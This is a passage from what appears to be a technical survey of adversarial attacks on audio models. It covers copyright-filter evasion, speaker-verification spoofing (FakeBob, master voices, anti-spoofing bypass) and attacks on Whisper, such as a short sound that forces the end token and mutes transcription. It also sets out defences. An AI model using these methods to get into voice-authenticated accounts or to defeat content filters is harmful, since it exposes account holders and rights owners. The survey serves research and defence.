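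Software will still produce a sound. If it rebuilds the frames as (0, 0) and (1, 1) and averages the two values of b, the samples are 0, ½ and 1. Their magnitudes are ½ and ½ in the first frame, and 1½ and ½ in the second. The classifier receives these magnitudes instead of the ones the attacker calculated, so it may no longer make the intended mistake.

A gradient step can produce negative magnitudes, which are meaningless, and the spectrogram lacks the phase needed to turn it back into sound. After every step, Kereliuk and colleagues therefore set negative magnitudes to zero, took the phase from the original recording, converted the result to sound and recomputed its spectrogram. This is one pass of a standard procedure called the Griffin–Lim algorithm. Each new step then started from a spectrogram that a sound could have.

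*From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) describes white-box attackers who feed altered spectrograms directly to the network, and says that converting these spectrograms to sound is not technically difficult. But feeding in a spectrogram requires bypassing the part of the system that computes it, which an attacker who can only upload a file or play a sound cannot do.

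An attack on a spectrogram can survive conversion back to sound, at least in part. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) altered spectrograms of western music and reduced the accuracy of a network that takes spectrograms as input from 81.9% to 12.1%. When they rebuilt the sound, the accuracy of a different network, which takes raw waveforms, fell from 78.3% to 27.9%, though the rebuilding itself may account for some of that fall. Mel spectrograms lose even more information. *WaveGuard* (2021), which uses conversion to a mel spectrogram and back as a defence, found that the rebuilt audio had different mel features from the original.

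It is usually simpler to change the waveform and compute the gradient through the spectrogram, as Carlini and Wagner did with DeepSpeech. Every step then produces a valid sound.

### One perturbation for many sounds

Some classifiers take the raw waveform as input, so attackers don't have to rebuild a sound from a spectrogram. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked five such networks trained on UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds in ten classes such as sirens, drilling and gunshots. They looked for a single perturbation that would make a network misclassify any recording.

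They compared two methods. The greedy one, borrowed from image research, goes through the training clips in turn. It skips a clip that v already fools, and otherwise adds the smallest extra change that fools it. Their own penalty method minimises

20 · log₁₀(RMS of v) + c · G

over batches of clips, where the first term measures the loudness of v, G is the margin loss given above and c sets its weight. It keeps using all the clips, including those that v already fools.

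They made each perturbation from 1,000 clips and tested it on 874 others:

| Method | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67% to 90% | 41% to 89% |
| Penalty | 85% to 97% | 83% to 92% |

The penalty method's signal-to-noise ratio averaged between 19 and 30 dB. Even a perturbation made from a single clip produced the attacker's label 60% of the time on one network. By contrast, Lu and colleagues' universal perturbation never worked on a CTC recogniser.

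Listeners could hear the noise but still recognised the sounds. The perturbations worked poorly over the air and transferred poorly to the other networks. Targeted perturbations from the penalty method produced the attacker's label on those networks 10% to 25% of the time, little better than chance with ten classes. Those from the greedy method did so 11% to 53% of the time, perhaps because the penalty method fits its perturbations more closely to the network it attacks.

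### Copyright filters

A copyright filter compares an upload with a library of known recordings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (2019), Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein argued that such filters are especially vulnerable to adversarial examples. The attacker uploads a file, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive a loudspeaker and microphone. Most uploads also match nothing in the library, so a filter that blocked uploads on low-confidence matches would block many legitimate ones. An attacker therefore only has to lower the confidence of the match.

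Companies keep their filters secret, so Saadatpanah and colleagues built a surrogate from the published method behind Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The method computes a spectrogram and keeps only the positions of its peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them. The pattern of peaks is the song's fingerprint, and it holds up well under ordinary noise. Nothing in this method involves training, but each step can be written as a layer of a neural network, including the search for peaks. If φ(i) is the magnitude at point i, that point is a peak when

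φ(i) = max of φ(j) over all points j near i.

With a smooth version of the maximum, the attacker can compute gradients and move the peaks.

Moving each peak by a single position fools the surrogate but is unlikely to fool a different system. Saadatpanah and colleagues therefore used a loss that compares a wide and a narrow window around each original peak. It pushes the strongest point in the wide window to exceed everything in the narrow one by a set margin, which leaves no peak near the old position. A "remix" version also pulls the fingerprint towards that of another song to make the added sound more musical.

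They tried both versions on 30-second excerpts of Stevie Wonder's "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" and Kesha's "Tik Tok". The altered excerpts evaded AudioTag, a music recognition service, and YouTube's Content ID. The perturbation used against AudioTag was hard to notice. Evading Content ID took a perturbation about three times as large, which was quite noticeable, although the songs were still easy to recognise. Random noise could also defeat both services, but it had to be four times as large as the perturbation used against AudioTag and three times as large as the one used against Content ID.

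Results from two songs show that evasion was possible in 2019, but not how often it would have worked. Fingerprinting methods have also changed since then. According to *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025), recent systems use neural networks trained to give original and modified audio similar fingerprints. *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification* (2025) tries to make the modifications used in training more realistic. Such training prepares a network for accidental damage, but Saadatpanah and colleagues expected that it would not stop an attacker, and that trained networks would be easier to attack than hand-designed fingerprints.

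### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer classifiers are more accurate, but attackers with white-box access still fool them. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, tested a transformer that recognises spoken keywords with 98.4% accuracy and two versions of a convolutional network, one for city sounds and one for urban scenes. They also trained a generator that alters a recording inside a neural codec, a network that compresses audio and reconstructs it. These are the targeted success rates:

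| Attack | Keywords | City sounds | Urban scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 3.6% | 12.2% | 14.7% |
| Ten gradient steps | 12.6% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Optimisation with 50 steps | 66.2% | 92.2% | 96.7% |
| Codec generator | 77.7% | 97.2% | 94.1% |

Single steps did barely better than chance, as with DeepSpeech, so a targeted attack on a classifier also needs repeated steps. The generator's main advantage is that it took 7 milliseconds per keyword, compared with 13 seconds for the optimisation. This speed could make attacks on live audio practical. An older generator that works directly on waveforms did better on keywords, at 93.6%. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit the change inside the codec rather than in the waveform and report neither SNR nor a listening test, so it is hard to judge how the results sound.

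Sound event detection lies between classification and transcription, because the system must also locate the start and end of each sound. Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, inserted or deleted events lasting three seconds. They perturbed only that stretch of audio and added a second loss that penalises changes to the rest of the output. On a recent transformer, the attack changed 91.8% of the intended output and 0.7% of the rest, at an SNR of 13.6 dB. An ordinary attack on the whole clip changed 99.1% of the intended output and 3.6% of the rest, at 9.3 dB.

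Su and colleagues combine the two kinds of change into one score, which is less informative than reporting them separately. Another attack made only 50.9% of the intended changes but still scored 98.0%, compared with 99.1% for theirs. They suggest that a burglar could hide the sound of breaking glass, but they fitted each perturbation to a known recording. A burglar would have to prepare the perturbation before the glass broke and play it in time with the sound.

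Music classifiers are also still vulnerable. *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages that matter most to the classifier and uses a generative network to rewrite them. Without access to the weights, it finds these passages by silencing short stretches and checking how much the output changes. Against a genre classifier, the paper reports success rates of 93.5% with the weights and 77.9% without them, counting any wrong genre as a success. Listeners rated the sound 3.8 and 3.3 out of 5, respectively. But the paper also gives the classifier's accuracy under the attack with the weights as 46.6%, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 93.5%.

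An attacker may not need any access to the target if it shares a public component with other systems. Many audio systems reuse CLAP, a family of networks that match sounds with written descriptions. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, built attacks on four public CLAP models and tried them on other systems without sending those systems any queries. They either added a perturbation to a recording or generated a new sound of the same kind, such as a different gunshot, that CLAP would misjudge. The table gives results for ESC-50, a collection of 50 kinds of everyday sound:

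| System | Its encoder | Wrong label, perturbation | Wrong label, new sound | Attacker's label, perturbation | Attacker's label, new sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 1 | Public CLAP, unchanged | 71.2% | 88.0% | 26.5% | 45.4% |
| Pengi | CLAP, fine-tuned | 49.8% | 86.2% | 14.3% | 31.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Separately trained relative of CLAP | 18.3% | 69.2% | 3.3% | 8.2% |

Perturbations transferred much less well to encoders that were less like the public models, while new sounds still caused many errors. Torp and colleagues also played the new sounds through a small loudspeaker on a noisy street and recorded them with an iPhone. Audio Flamingo 2 gave the attacker's label for 18% to 19% of these recordings. That is more than twice the 8.2% for ESC-50 files fed in directly, so the two tests probably differed in more than playback.

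The new sounds count as adversarial only if people would still label them correctly. Torp and colleagues used two other audio models to check this, and accepted a clip if either model gave the original class at least 90% confidence. Some of the accepted gunshots may therefore not sound much like gunshots to a person, which would make the attack look stronger than it is.

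## Attacks on speaker verification

A speaker verifier can only accept or reject, so it has even fewer possible outputs than the classifiers above. Banks and online shops use verifiers to authenticate customers, so a wrong answer can give a stranger access to someone's account. The verifier bases its decision on a single score, which an impostor only has to raise above a threshold.

### How a verifier scores a voice

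A customer first enrols by giving the system a few recordings. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, and many systems average these embeddings:

v = (u₁ + … + u_n) / n.

When someone later claims to be that customer, the network computes the embedding u of the new recording. The system then measures how closely u and v point in the same direction, using the cosine similarity:

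S = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The score S is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if S reaches a threshold θ. Suppose v is (1, 0) and θ is 0.7. A voice with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6, so the system rejects it. Real embeddings often have 192 to 512 numbers, and some systems use scores that can exceed 1, but the threshold works the same way.

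Developers usually train the network to classify recordings by speaker, using thousands of speakers. They then discard the final layer, which identifies the speaker, and use the output of the layer before it as the embedding. This lets the system compare the voices of people who were not in the training data.

Verification checks one claimed identity, while identification picks a speaker from a group. A closed-set identification system always names someone in the group. An open-set system names the person with the highest score only if that score reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects the recording. Some verification systems also require a particular phrase, while others accept any speech.

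A verifier can err by accepting an impostor (a false acceptance) or rejecting a real customer (a false rejection). Suppose 1,000 customers and 1,000 impostors try a system. At a threshold of 0.6, it rejects 20 customers (2%) and accepts 80 impostors (8%). At 0.7, it rejects 50 customers and accepts 50 impostors. Both error rates are now 5%, which is the system's equal error rate (EER). A bank might choose an even higher threshold and tolerate more complaints from customers.

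Researchers also use the EER to measure attacks, with adversarial examples in place of ordinary impostors. An EER above 50% means that the adversarial examples generally score higher than the real customers, so no threshold can accept most customers while rejecting most adversarial examples.

### Why one score is easier to force than a sentence

An impostor who starts with a recording x of their own voice can minimise

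max(θ − S(x + δ), −κ).

This is the margin loss used against classifiers, with the threshold in place of the highest competing score. In the example above, moving the embedding from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, and the system accepts the impostor.

An attack on a speech recogniser must get every character of the attacker's sentence right, whereas a speaker verifier combines the whole recording into one embedding, so the attacker can change whichever parts raise the score most. The embedding also doesn't need to match the customer's embedding v exactly. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, the verifier accepts any embedding within about 45 degrees of v. The attacker does need some information about the customer's voice, which can come from recordings or from the scores the system returns.

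The first attack of this kind used a single gradient step, the method that had made little progress against DeepSpeech. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) trained verifiers on two speech collections, YOHO and NTIMIT, with two kinds of acoustic features. The attack raised the false acceptance rate from 1–11% to 70–95%, depending on the verifier.

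Those figures come from altering the features directly. When Kreuk and colleagues converted the features back to sound, the examples still transferred to other verifiers. False acceptances rose from 12% to 46% on a verifier trained on the other collection, and from 16% to 46% on one that used different features. In an ABX test, listeners matched the clips correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The verifiers were weak by later standards, with an accuracy of 82% to 88% before the attack.

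### Finding the threshold without the weights

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced FakeBob, an attack on systems that return a score and a decision but keep the threshold θ secret. FakeBob first estimates θ. It takes a recording that the system rejects, whose score must be below θ, and sets a guess one tenth above that score. It then alters the recording until the score reaches the guess or the system accepts the recording. If the system still rejects it, FakeBob raises the guess by the same amount and repeats the process.

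With a starting score of 1.0, for example, the guesses would be 1.1, 1.2 and so on. If the true threshold were 1.45, the system would accept the recording before the score reached 1.5. The score at that moment can't be below the threshold and is usually only slightly above it. In one experiment, FakeBob took about ten minutes to estimate a threshold of 1.45 as 1.47.

FakeBob then estimates the gradient. In each round it makes 50 noisy copies of the recording in mirrored pairs, one with a random noise u added and the other with the same noise subtracted. It asks the system to score every copy and computes

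gradient ≈ (1 / mσ) · Σ f(x + σu_j) · u_j,

where f is the loss, m is the number of copies and σ sets the strength of the noise. If adding u gives a loss of 0.40 and subtracting it gives 0.46, that pair contributes a push towards u. The attack combines all the pairs, moves every sample one small step and repeats.

Chen and colleagues tried FakeBob on two older types of verifier and succeeded 99% of the time on each, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB. The attack took an average of 4,200 queries and 34 minutes per recording on the first type, and 1,950 queries and four minutes on the second. On the first type, it needed more than four times as many rounds when the impostor and the customer were of different sexes.

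The 99% figure is inflated because these verifiers already accepted more than one in ten ordinary impostors. A commercial system from the Chinese company Talentedsoft was much stricter, with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 0.15%. FakeBob still succeeded on every attempt, after about 2,500 queries on average. Occam, which had only transcripts to work from, was allowed far more queries. But a bank that locks an account after a few failed logins would still stop FakeBob, unless the attacker had a similar system to practise on.

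### Transfer and playback

Microsoft's Azure service returned no scores, so Chen and colleagues had to make their examples on another system. For open-set identification, at an SNR of 6.8 dB, 26% of the examples made Azure name the chosen speaker. Louder perturbations raised this to 34%.

Azure's verifier was more resistant. It gave no decision on 190 of 200 examples because they were too noisy, and it accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports a 10% success rate, but one success in 200 attempts is a fairer description.

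The researchers also played adversarial examples through a portable loudspeaker to an iPhone in a quiet room. The perturbations were much louder than in examples fed in as files, with an SNR of 7.8 dB. All the examples fooled an open-set system from up to one metre away, but the success rate fell to 70% at two metres, 40% at four and 10% at eight. Background noise also weakened the attack, though it made the system reject more genuine speakers.

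In a listening test, 85% of responses reported noise in adversarial examples that still worked after playback, compared with 11% for ordinary recordings. Listeners mistook a working example and an unaltered clip of the same person for different speakers 54% of the time, but they made the same mistake with two unaltered clips 42% of the time. A guard who doesn't know the voices could therefore miss the attack or blame the noise on a bad connection.

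Newer verifiers are more accurate but still vulnerable. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, attacked four neural verifiers whose equal error rates were between about 1% and 2% on ordinary speech. The attack always worked when they had access to the weights. Examples made on one verifier fooled another 11% to 78% of the time, depending on the pair. Examples made on three verifiers at once fooled the fourth 67% to 89% of the time. Targeted examples had transferred far less often between copies of DeepSpeech.

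Wang and colleagues then played their examples in a soundproof studio, 30 centimetres from the microphone. Examples made for ECAPA, a widely used verifier, still worked every time. On RawNet, which takes the raw waveform as input, the success rate fell from 100% to 33.5%. The researchers trained a network to imitate playback by particular loudspeakers and phones, and using it while making the perturbation raised the rate to 66.9%. A quiet studio and a short distance make the attack easier, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a microphone across a room.

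### Universal perturbations and master voices

An impostor who has to answer questions can't spend half an hour preparing each sentence. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the same perturbation makes many different recordings resemble one chosen speaker. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) built such perturbations for a system that uses x-vectors, an early type of neural speaker embedding. The optimisation simulated playback in different rooms.

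The average success rate was 99.95% at a noise level of about −19 dB and 84% at −34 dB. Some speakers were much harder to imitate than others, and at −34 dB the success rate for the hardest was 53%. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (2021) also describes a targeted universal perturbation meant to survive playback. AdvPulse, described earlier, shortens the perturbation to less than a second.

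A master voice does the opposite and makes one recording match many people. An attacker could use it to unlock a phone found in the street without knowing anything about its owner. Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, made master voices by raising a recording's average similarity to a large group of speakers:

average of S(u, v_i) over all enrolled recordings i.

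With cosine scores, this pulls the embedding towards the group's average direction. Suppose three people's embeddings point at −40, 0 and 40 degrees, and the threshold is 0.75, which allows a difference of about 41 degrees. A voice at 0 degrees matches all three people, while a voice at −40 degrees matches only two. Real embeddings have many more dimensions and spread out more, so no single voice matches everyone.

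Marras and colleagues optimised each recording on one group of 1,000 people and tested it on another 1,000, treating men and women separately. They set the threshold so that the verifier accepted 1% of ordinary impostors. The starting recordings matched an average of 2.4% of the women and 0.4% of the men. After optimisation, they matched 69% of the women and 38% of the men. The researchers attribute the higher match rate for women to an accidental bias in the verifiers, which already gave female impostors higher scores.

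These results come from a white-box attack on VGGVox, a rather inaccurate verifier that rejected 23% of genuine attempts with short clips at the strict threshold. A more accurate verifier might be less vulnerable to master voices. Altering the spectrogram instead of the waveform worked much less well once the researchers converted the result back to sound. A different scoring rule reduced the share of women matched from 68% to 28%.

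Phones often allow several attempts before asking for a PIN, so an attacker can try a different master voice each time. Marras and colleagues first choose the master voice that matches the most people, then the one that matches the most of the remaining people, and so on. They also use a voice-cloning system to generate any sentence in a master voice, and report that some of these voices transfer to other verifiers.

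### Getting past the detector of fake speech

A voice clone can fool a verifier without any adversarial perturbation, because the clone really does sound like the customer. Companies therefore add a countermeasure, a detector that tries to tell live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech. An attacker now has to satisfy two conditions:

S(x) ≥ θ and C(x) ≥ τ,

where C is the detector's score for genuine speech and τ is its threshold. Improving one score can lower the other.

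Todisco, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *Malacopula*, found exactly this problem. Their attack passes cloned speech through a filter that makes it sound more like the customer to the verifier:

y = Σ (x^k ∗ c_k), summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here x^k is the recording with every sample raised to the power k, and c_k is a short filter that the attacker adjusts. The powers create new frequencies, just as the squared term in a microphone turns ultrasound into audible frequencies, whereas an ordinary filter can only strengthen, weaken or delay frequencies already present. One version has five filters of 257 numbers each. The attacker tunes them once for a given customer and cloning method, and can then use them on any sentence in real time.

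Malacopula's filters raised the EER on all three verifiers tested, including two that the researchers had not used to compute the gradient. They also sharply reduced speech quality, according to an automatic measure. AASIST, a popular detector of fake speech, detected the filtered speech more easily for 11 of 13 cloning methods, and only slightly less easily for the other two. Malacopula therefore attacks only the verifier. Todisco and colleagues had earlier built Malafide, a filter that attacks detectors, but an impostor would need a single sound that passes both checks.

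Kassis and Hengartner, in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), attacked the combined system. An earlier version, *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), describes attacks through a smartphone app and over a phone call, without access to the system's internals. It reports that the fake speech also fools people.

The University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports the best-known result, a 99% success rate within six attempts, but only against some of the less sophisticated systems. If the attempts were independent, a 54% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 99%. Amazon Connect, a service for call centres, was harder to fool. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals can break voice authentication with 99% success rate* reports that one four-second attack worked 10% of the time, rising to over 40% in less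 than thirty seconds. Five independent attempts at 10% would give 41%, so limiting the number of attempts would help a good deal.

Since then, researchers have begun to test detectors against such attacks more systematically. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) was the first in a long-running series of detection challenges to include adversarial attacks. The attacks badly weakened the organisers' baseline systems, but the entrants' detectors did substantially better. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) presents another black-box attack that targets both the verifier and the detector. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* describes existing countermeasures as largely reactive and vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

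Cloning a voice takes much less effort than any of these attacks, because the attacker doesn't need the verifier's weights or thousands of queries. The University of Waterloo says that a convincing copy needs as little as five minutes of recorded speech, and SUAD, the ultrasonic attack through a tabletop, needs only about five seconds. If a system has no detector, an attacker with a recording of the customer would usually do better to clone the voice.

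Adversarial methods are worth the extra work when a detector blocks a cloned voice, or when the attacker has no recording of the victim and has to rely on a master voice. Chen and colleagues add that someone nearby may know the victim and would hear the victim's voice in a clone, while FakeBob's examples are meant to keep the impostor's own voice.

### Defences for verifiers

Asking the speaker to read a new random sentence makes it harder for an attacker to prepare a recording in advance. FakeBob takes several minutes to generate each example, which *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022) describes as a limit on its practical use. A random sentence would not stop a universal perturbation or a filter like Malacopula, since both work on sentences the attacker has not seen.

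Wang and colleagues built a detector for adversarial examples and a dataset to test it. The dataset, AdvSV 2.0, has about 630,000 recordings totaling 800 hours, most of them played through three loudspeakers and recorded on three phones. The detector is trained only on genuine speech, so its developers don't have to guess which attacks it will face. It fits a small sphere around the features of genuine speech and treats any recording whose features fall outside the sphere as an attack.

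The detector's equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean audiobook recordings but 19.9% of ordinary clips from VoxCeleb2, a collection of speech from YouTube. A bank whose customers call from noisy streets could expect many false alarms. Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attack, so it is unknown whether an attacker could keep a perturbation's features inside the sphere.

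Another approach is to rebuild the recording and check whether the verifier's score changes. Rebuilding should hardly affect ordinary speech, but it should destroy a fragile perturbation and lower the impostor's score. *MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise step by step. The detector hides 10% of the mel spectrogram and adds noise, then the model reconstructs the original using a transcript.

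When set to flag 5% of ordinary recordings, MDD caught 96.9% of adversarial examples made for ECAPA. Passing its reconstructed speech to the verifier reduced the EER under attack from 73.2% to 18.0%, but raised the EER on ordinary speech from 1.4% to 4.0%. MDD is therefore much better at detecting adversarial examples than at repairing them. Bai and colleagues report no adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows about MDD tries to make a perturbation that still works after reconstruction.

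Much the same group did test an adaptive attacker in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They began with AudioPure, a purifier that adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model. Adding the noise provided almost all the protection. The EER under attack was 69.35% without a defence, 4.05% with the noise alone and 3.85% with both steps.

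They therefore dropped the slow removal step and trained a network to choose better noise. Their purifier, PnP-Diff, computes

x̂ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε(x),

where a sets how much of the original recording remains, and ε(x) is a mixture of random noise and noise chosen for that recording. Training rewards the network when the purified speech still resembles the right speaker, whether or not the input was adversarial. A ten-second recording takes about 0.14 seconds to process, including the verifier's own work.

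For the adaptive test, the attacker had the weights of both the purifier and the verifier, and followed the gradient through both. The table gives the EER on ECAPA, with 50 steps for each attack:

| Defence | Ordinary speech | Attack on the verifier alone | Attack on verifier and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
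| PnP-Gaussian (simply adds the chosen noise) | 4.30% | 6.70% | 53.30% |
| PnP-Diff | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| PnP-Diff, stronger noise | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

Random noise was one of the best defences against attackers who didn't take the defence into account, but PnP-Diff held up much better against those who did. PnP-Diff outperformed AudioPure only when it used the stronger noise. Its clearer advantages are its speed and smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary speech. It also reduced FakeBob's success rate from 76.6% to 3.4%.

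A stronger adaptive attack may be possible. The purifier draws new random noise each time, so a gradient computed from one draw may not work against the next. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, as in expectation over transformation, but Bai and colleagues do not describe doing so. The EERs of 9% to 11% are therefore better read as a lower bound on the damage an informed attacker could do.

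## Attacks on Whisper and other large speech models

Whisper copes with music, echoes and background noise that cause many other recognisers to fail, but it is still vulnerable to perturbations chosen by an attacker. It uses special tokens to select a language and a task and to end its output, and attackers have found sounds that have the same effect as these tokens.

### From a 30-second window to text

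Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. The data included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations. The models range from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. *DiCoW* (2025) adapts a later version of Whisper to transcribe one chosen speaker. That version was trained on five million hours of audio, and an earlier Whisper model supplied the transcripts for four million of them.

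Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips with silence. It computes the logarithm of the energy in 80 mel bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows. The encoder, a Transformer, halves the number of columns, so each of its 1,500 outputs represents 20 milliseconds.

The decoder writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, based on the audio and the tokens before them. It begins with special tokens that mark the start, give the language (one of 99) and give the task, either transcribing the speech or translating it into English. Another can switch off timestamps. The text follows, and a final token marks the end. With French speech, "start, French, transcribe" leads to French text, while "start, French, translate" leads to English text. The application normally sets the task, and it can either set the language or let Whisper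 detect it. An attacker who supplies only the audio can't edit these tokens.

### Robust to noise, but not to attacks

Olivier and Raj tested every size of Whisper that existed in 2022, with access to the weights. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained only on LibriSpeech, the source of the test recordings. The middle columns give the WER with random noise as strong as the speech, then with an untargeted perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB. The last two columns give results for the targeted attack, which was meant to make the model output the "evil.com" sentence.

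| Model | Parameters | Clean speech | Hiss, 0 dB | Untargeted, 40 dB | Targeted success | Targeted SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
| Tiny, English-only | 39 million | 3.4% | 89.6% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 41.3 dB |
| Base, English-only | 74 million | 3.0% | 64.7% | 81.7% | 100% | 38.7 dB |
| Small, English-only | 244 million | 1.9% | 46.1% | 53.9% | 82.4% | 40.0 dB |
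| Medium, English-only | 769 million | 1.7% | 40.3% | 39.3% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
| Tiny, multilingual | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| Base, multilingual | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| Small, multilingual | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| Medium, multilingual | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| Large, multilingual | 1.55 billion | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

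The small multilingual Whisper model and the SpeechBrain model are about equally accurate on clean speech. Whisper had a much lower error rate under hiss (52.0% against 89.1%), but the two error rates were close under the untargeted attack (61.5% against 63.2%). Broad training had helped with noise but hardly at all with the attack. Random hiss pushes the input in every direction, so only a small part of it falls in directions that strongly affect the network's output, whereas an attacker can put all of the perturbation's power into those directions. As noted earlier, the largest model has nearly the same error rate under hiss as under the perturbation, and this holds at most other sizes too.

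Larger models withstood untargeted attacks better. The largest multilingual model had about a third of the smallest one's word error rate, but it still got about a third of the words wrong, which makes a transcript useless for most purposes. Multilingual training made no consistent difference, since the English-only models did better at two sizes and about the same at the other two.

The targeted attack was harder, and the standard version of Carlini and Wagner's method struggled. Olivier and Raj found that the first token was especially difficult to change, so they doubled its weight in the loss. If ℓ_i is the loss for the i-th of L tokens, the attacker minimises

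(2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L) / (L + 1),

along with the usual penalty on the size of the perturbation. Multilingual models resisted this attack better than English-only ones of the same size. The larger ones also needed louder perturbations, and the drop from 36.6 to 26.6 dB between the smallest and the largest means ten times the power. But with only 17 recordings, the differences in success rate between neighbouring sizes could easily be chance.

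### Confusing the language

Multilingual training also created a new weakness. When the application doesn't set the language, Whisper first chooses a language token, an ordinary classification task with 99 possible answers. The method that raised the WER for Armenian and Lithuanian above 100% attacked only this choice. It needed 30 steps, compared with as many as 2,000 for the targeted attack on the transcript.

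Olivier and Raj attacked language detection in Whisper's medium model, using 100 sentences in each of seven languages and making the model detect English, Tagalog or Serbian instead. The effect on transcription depended on how much of the true language Whisper had seen in training. For Czech, Danish and Indonesian, the word error rate could reach 75% or more, while for English and Italian it rose by 16 to 60 percentage points. For the languages with the least training data, the output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the true language and the wrongly detected one.

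They also made a universal version, a single 30-second perturbation fitted to 70 sentences. At almost 40 dB, it raised the WER by 20 to 40 points for all the languages. This attack should not work on an application that always sets the language itself, because Whisper then does not need to detect it.

### A sound that ends the transcript

The end token is an even more useful target, because Whisper outputs nothing if that token comes first after the opening ones. The attacker has to change only that one prediction. To make DeepSpeech output nothing, an attacker has to force a blank or a space in every frame, or 500 frames for a ten-second clip.

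Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would do this when placed before any speech. They trained it on a set of recordings x₁, …, x_J by maximising

Π Pr(first token = end | s followed by x_j), multiplied over all j,

where s is the added sound. It lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and none of its samples can exceed 2% of the largest value a file can hold. The researchers expected it to sound like static but did not test it on listeners. Because the sound comes before the speech, the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say or match its timing.

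The attack used a separate sound for each of eight models, developed using about five hours of LibriSpeech recordings and tested on other recordings from the same collection. It succeeds when the model produces an empty transcript.

| Size | English-only | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Base | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Small | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Medium | 99.5% | 97.8% |

A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then Whisper usually left out much of the speech. On the medium multilingual model, transcripts of the recordings where the attack failed averaged 43 words without it and 25 with it. Whisper has a token for audio without speech, but the attack did not trigger it, so checking for that token would not reveal the attack.

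Model size made little difference here, although the researchers did not attack the large model. Attacks on larger models took longer to compute, from about half an hour on one graphics processor for the tiny model to more than eight hours for the medium one. Larger models and multilingual models also resisted better when the researchers made the sound shorter or quieter.

The sounds worked well on other kinds of English speech. They muted between 92% and 100% of recordings from TED talks, BBC television and volunteers reading sentences aloud. They worked less well when Whisper was translating foreign speech into English:

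| Model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack succeeds less often as the language gets further from English, but on the small model Korean was the easiest language to mute. The sounds had been trained on English speech with the task set to transcription, and the test changed both the language and the task, so it is unclear which change weakened them more.

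None of the sounds worked on a different Whisper model in any of the six pairings the researchers tried. They then trained sounds on several models at once, but the best of these muted only two models. One sound trained on all four English-only models worked on tiny and medium but never on base or small.

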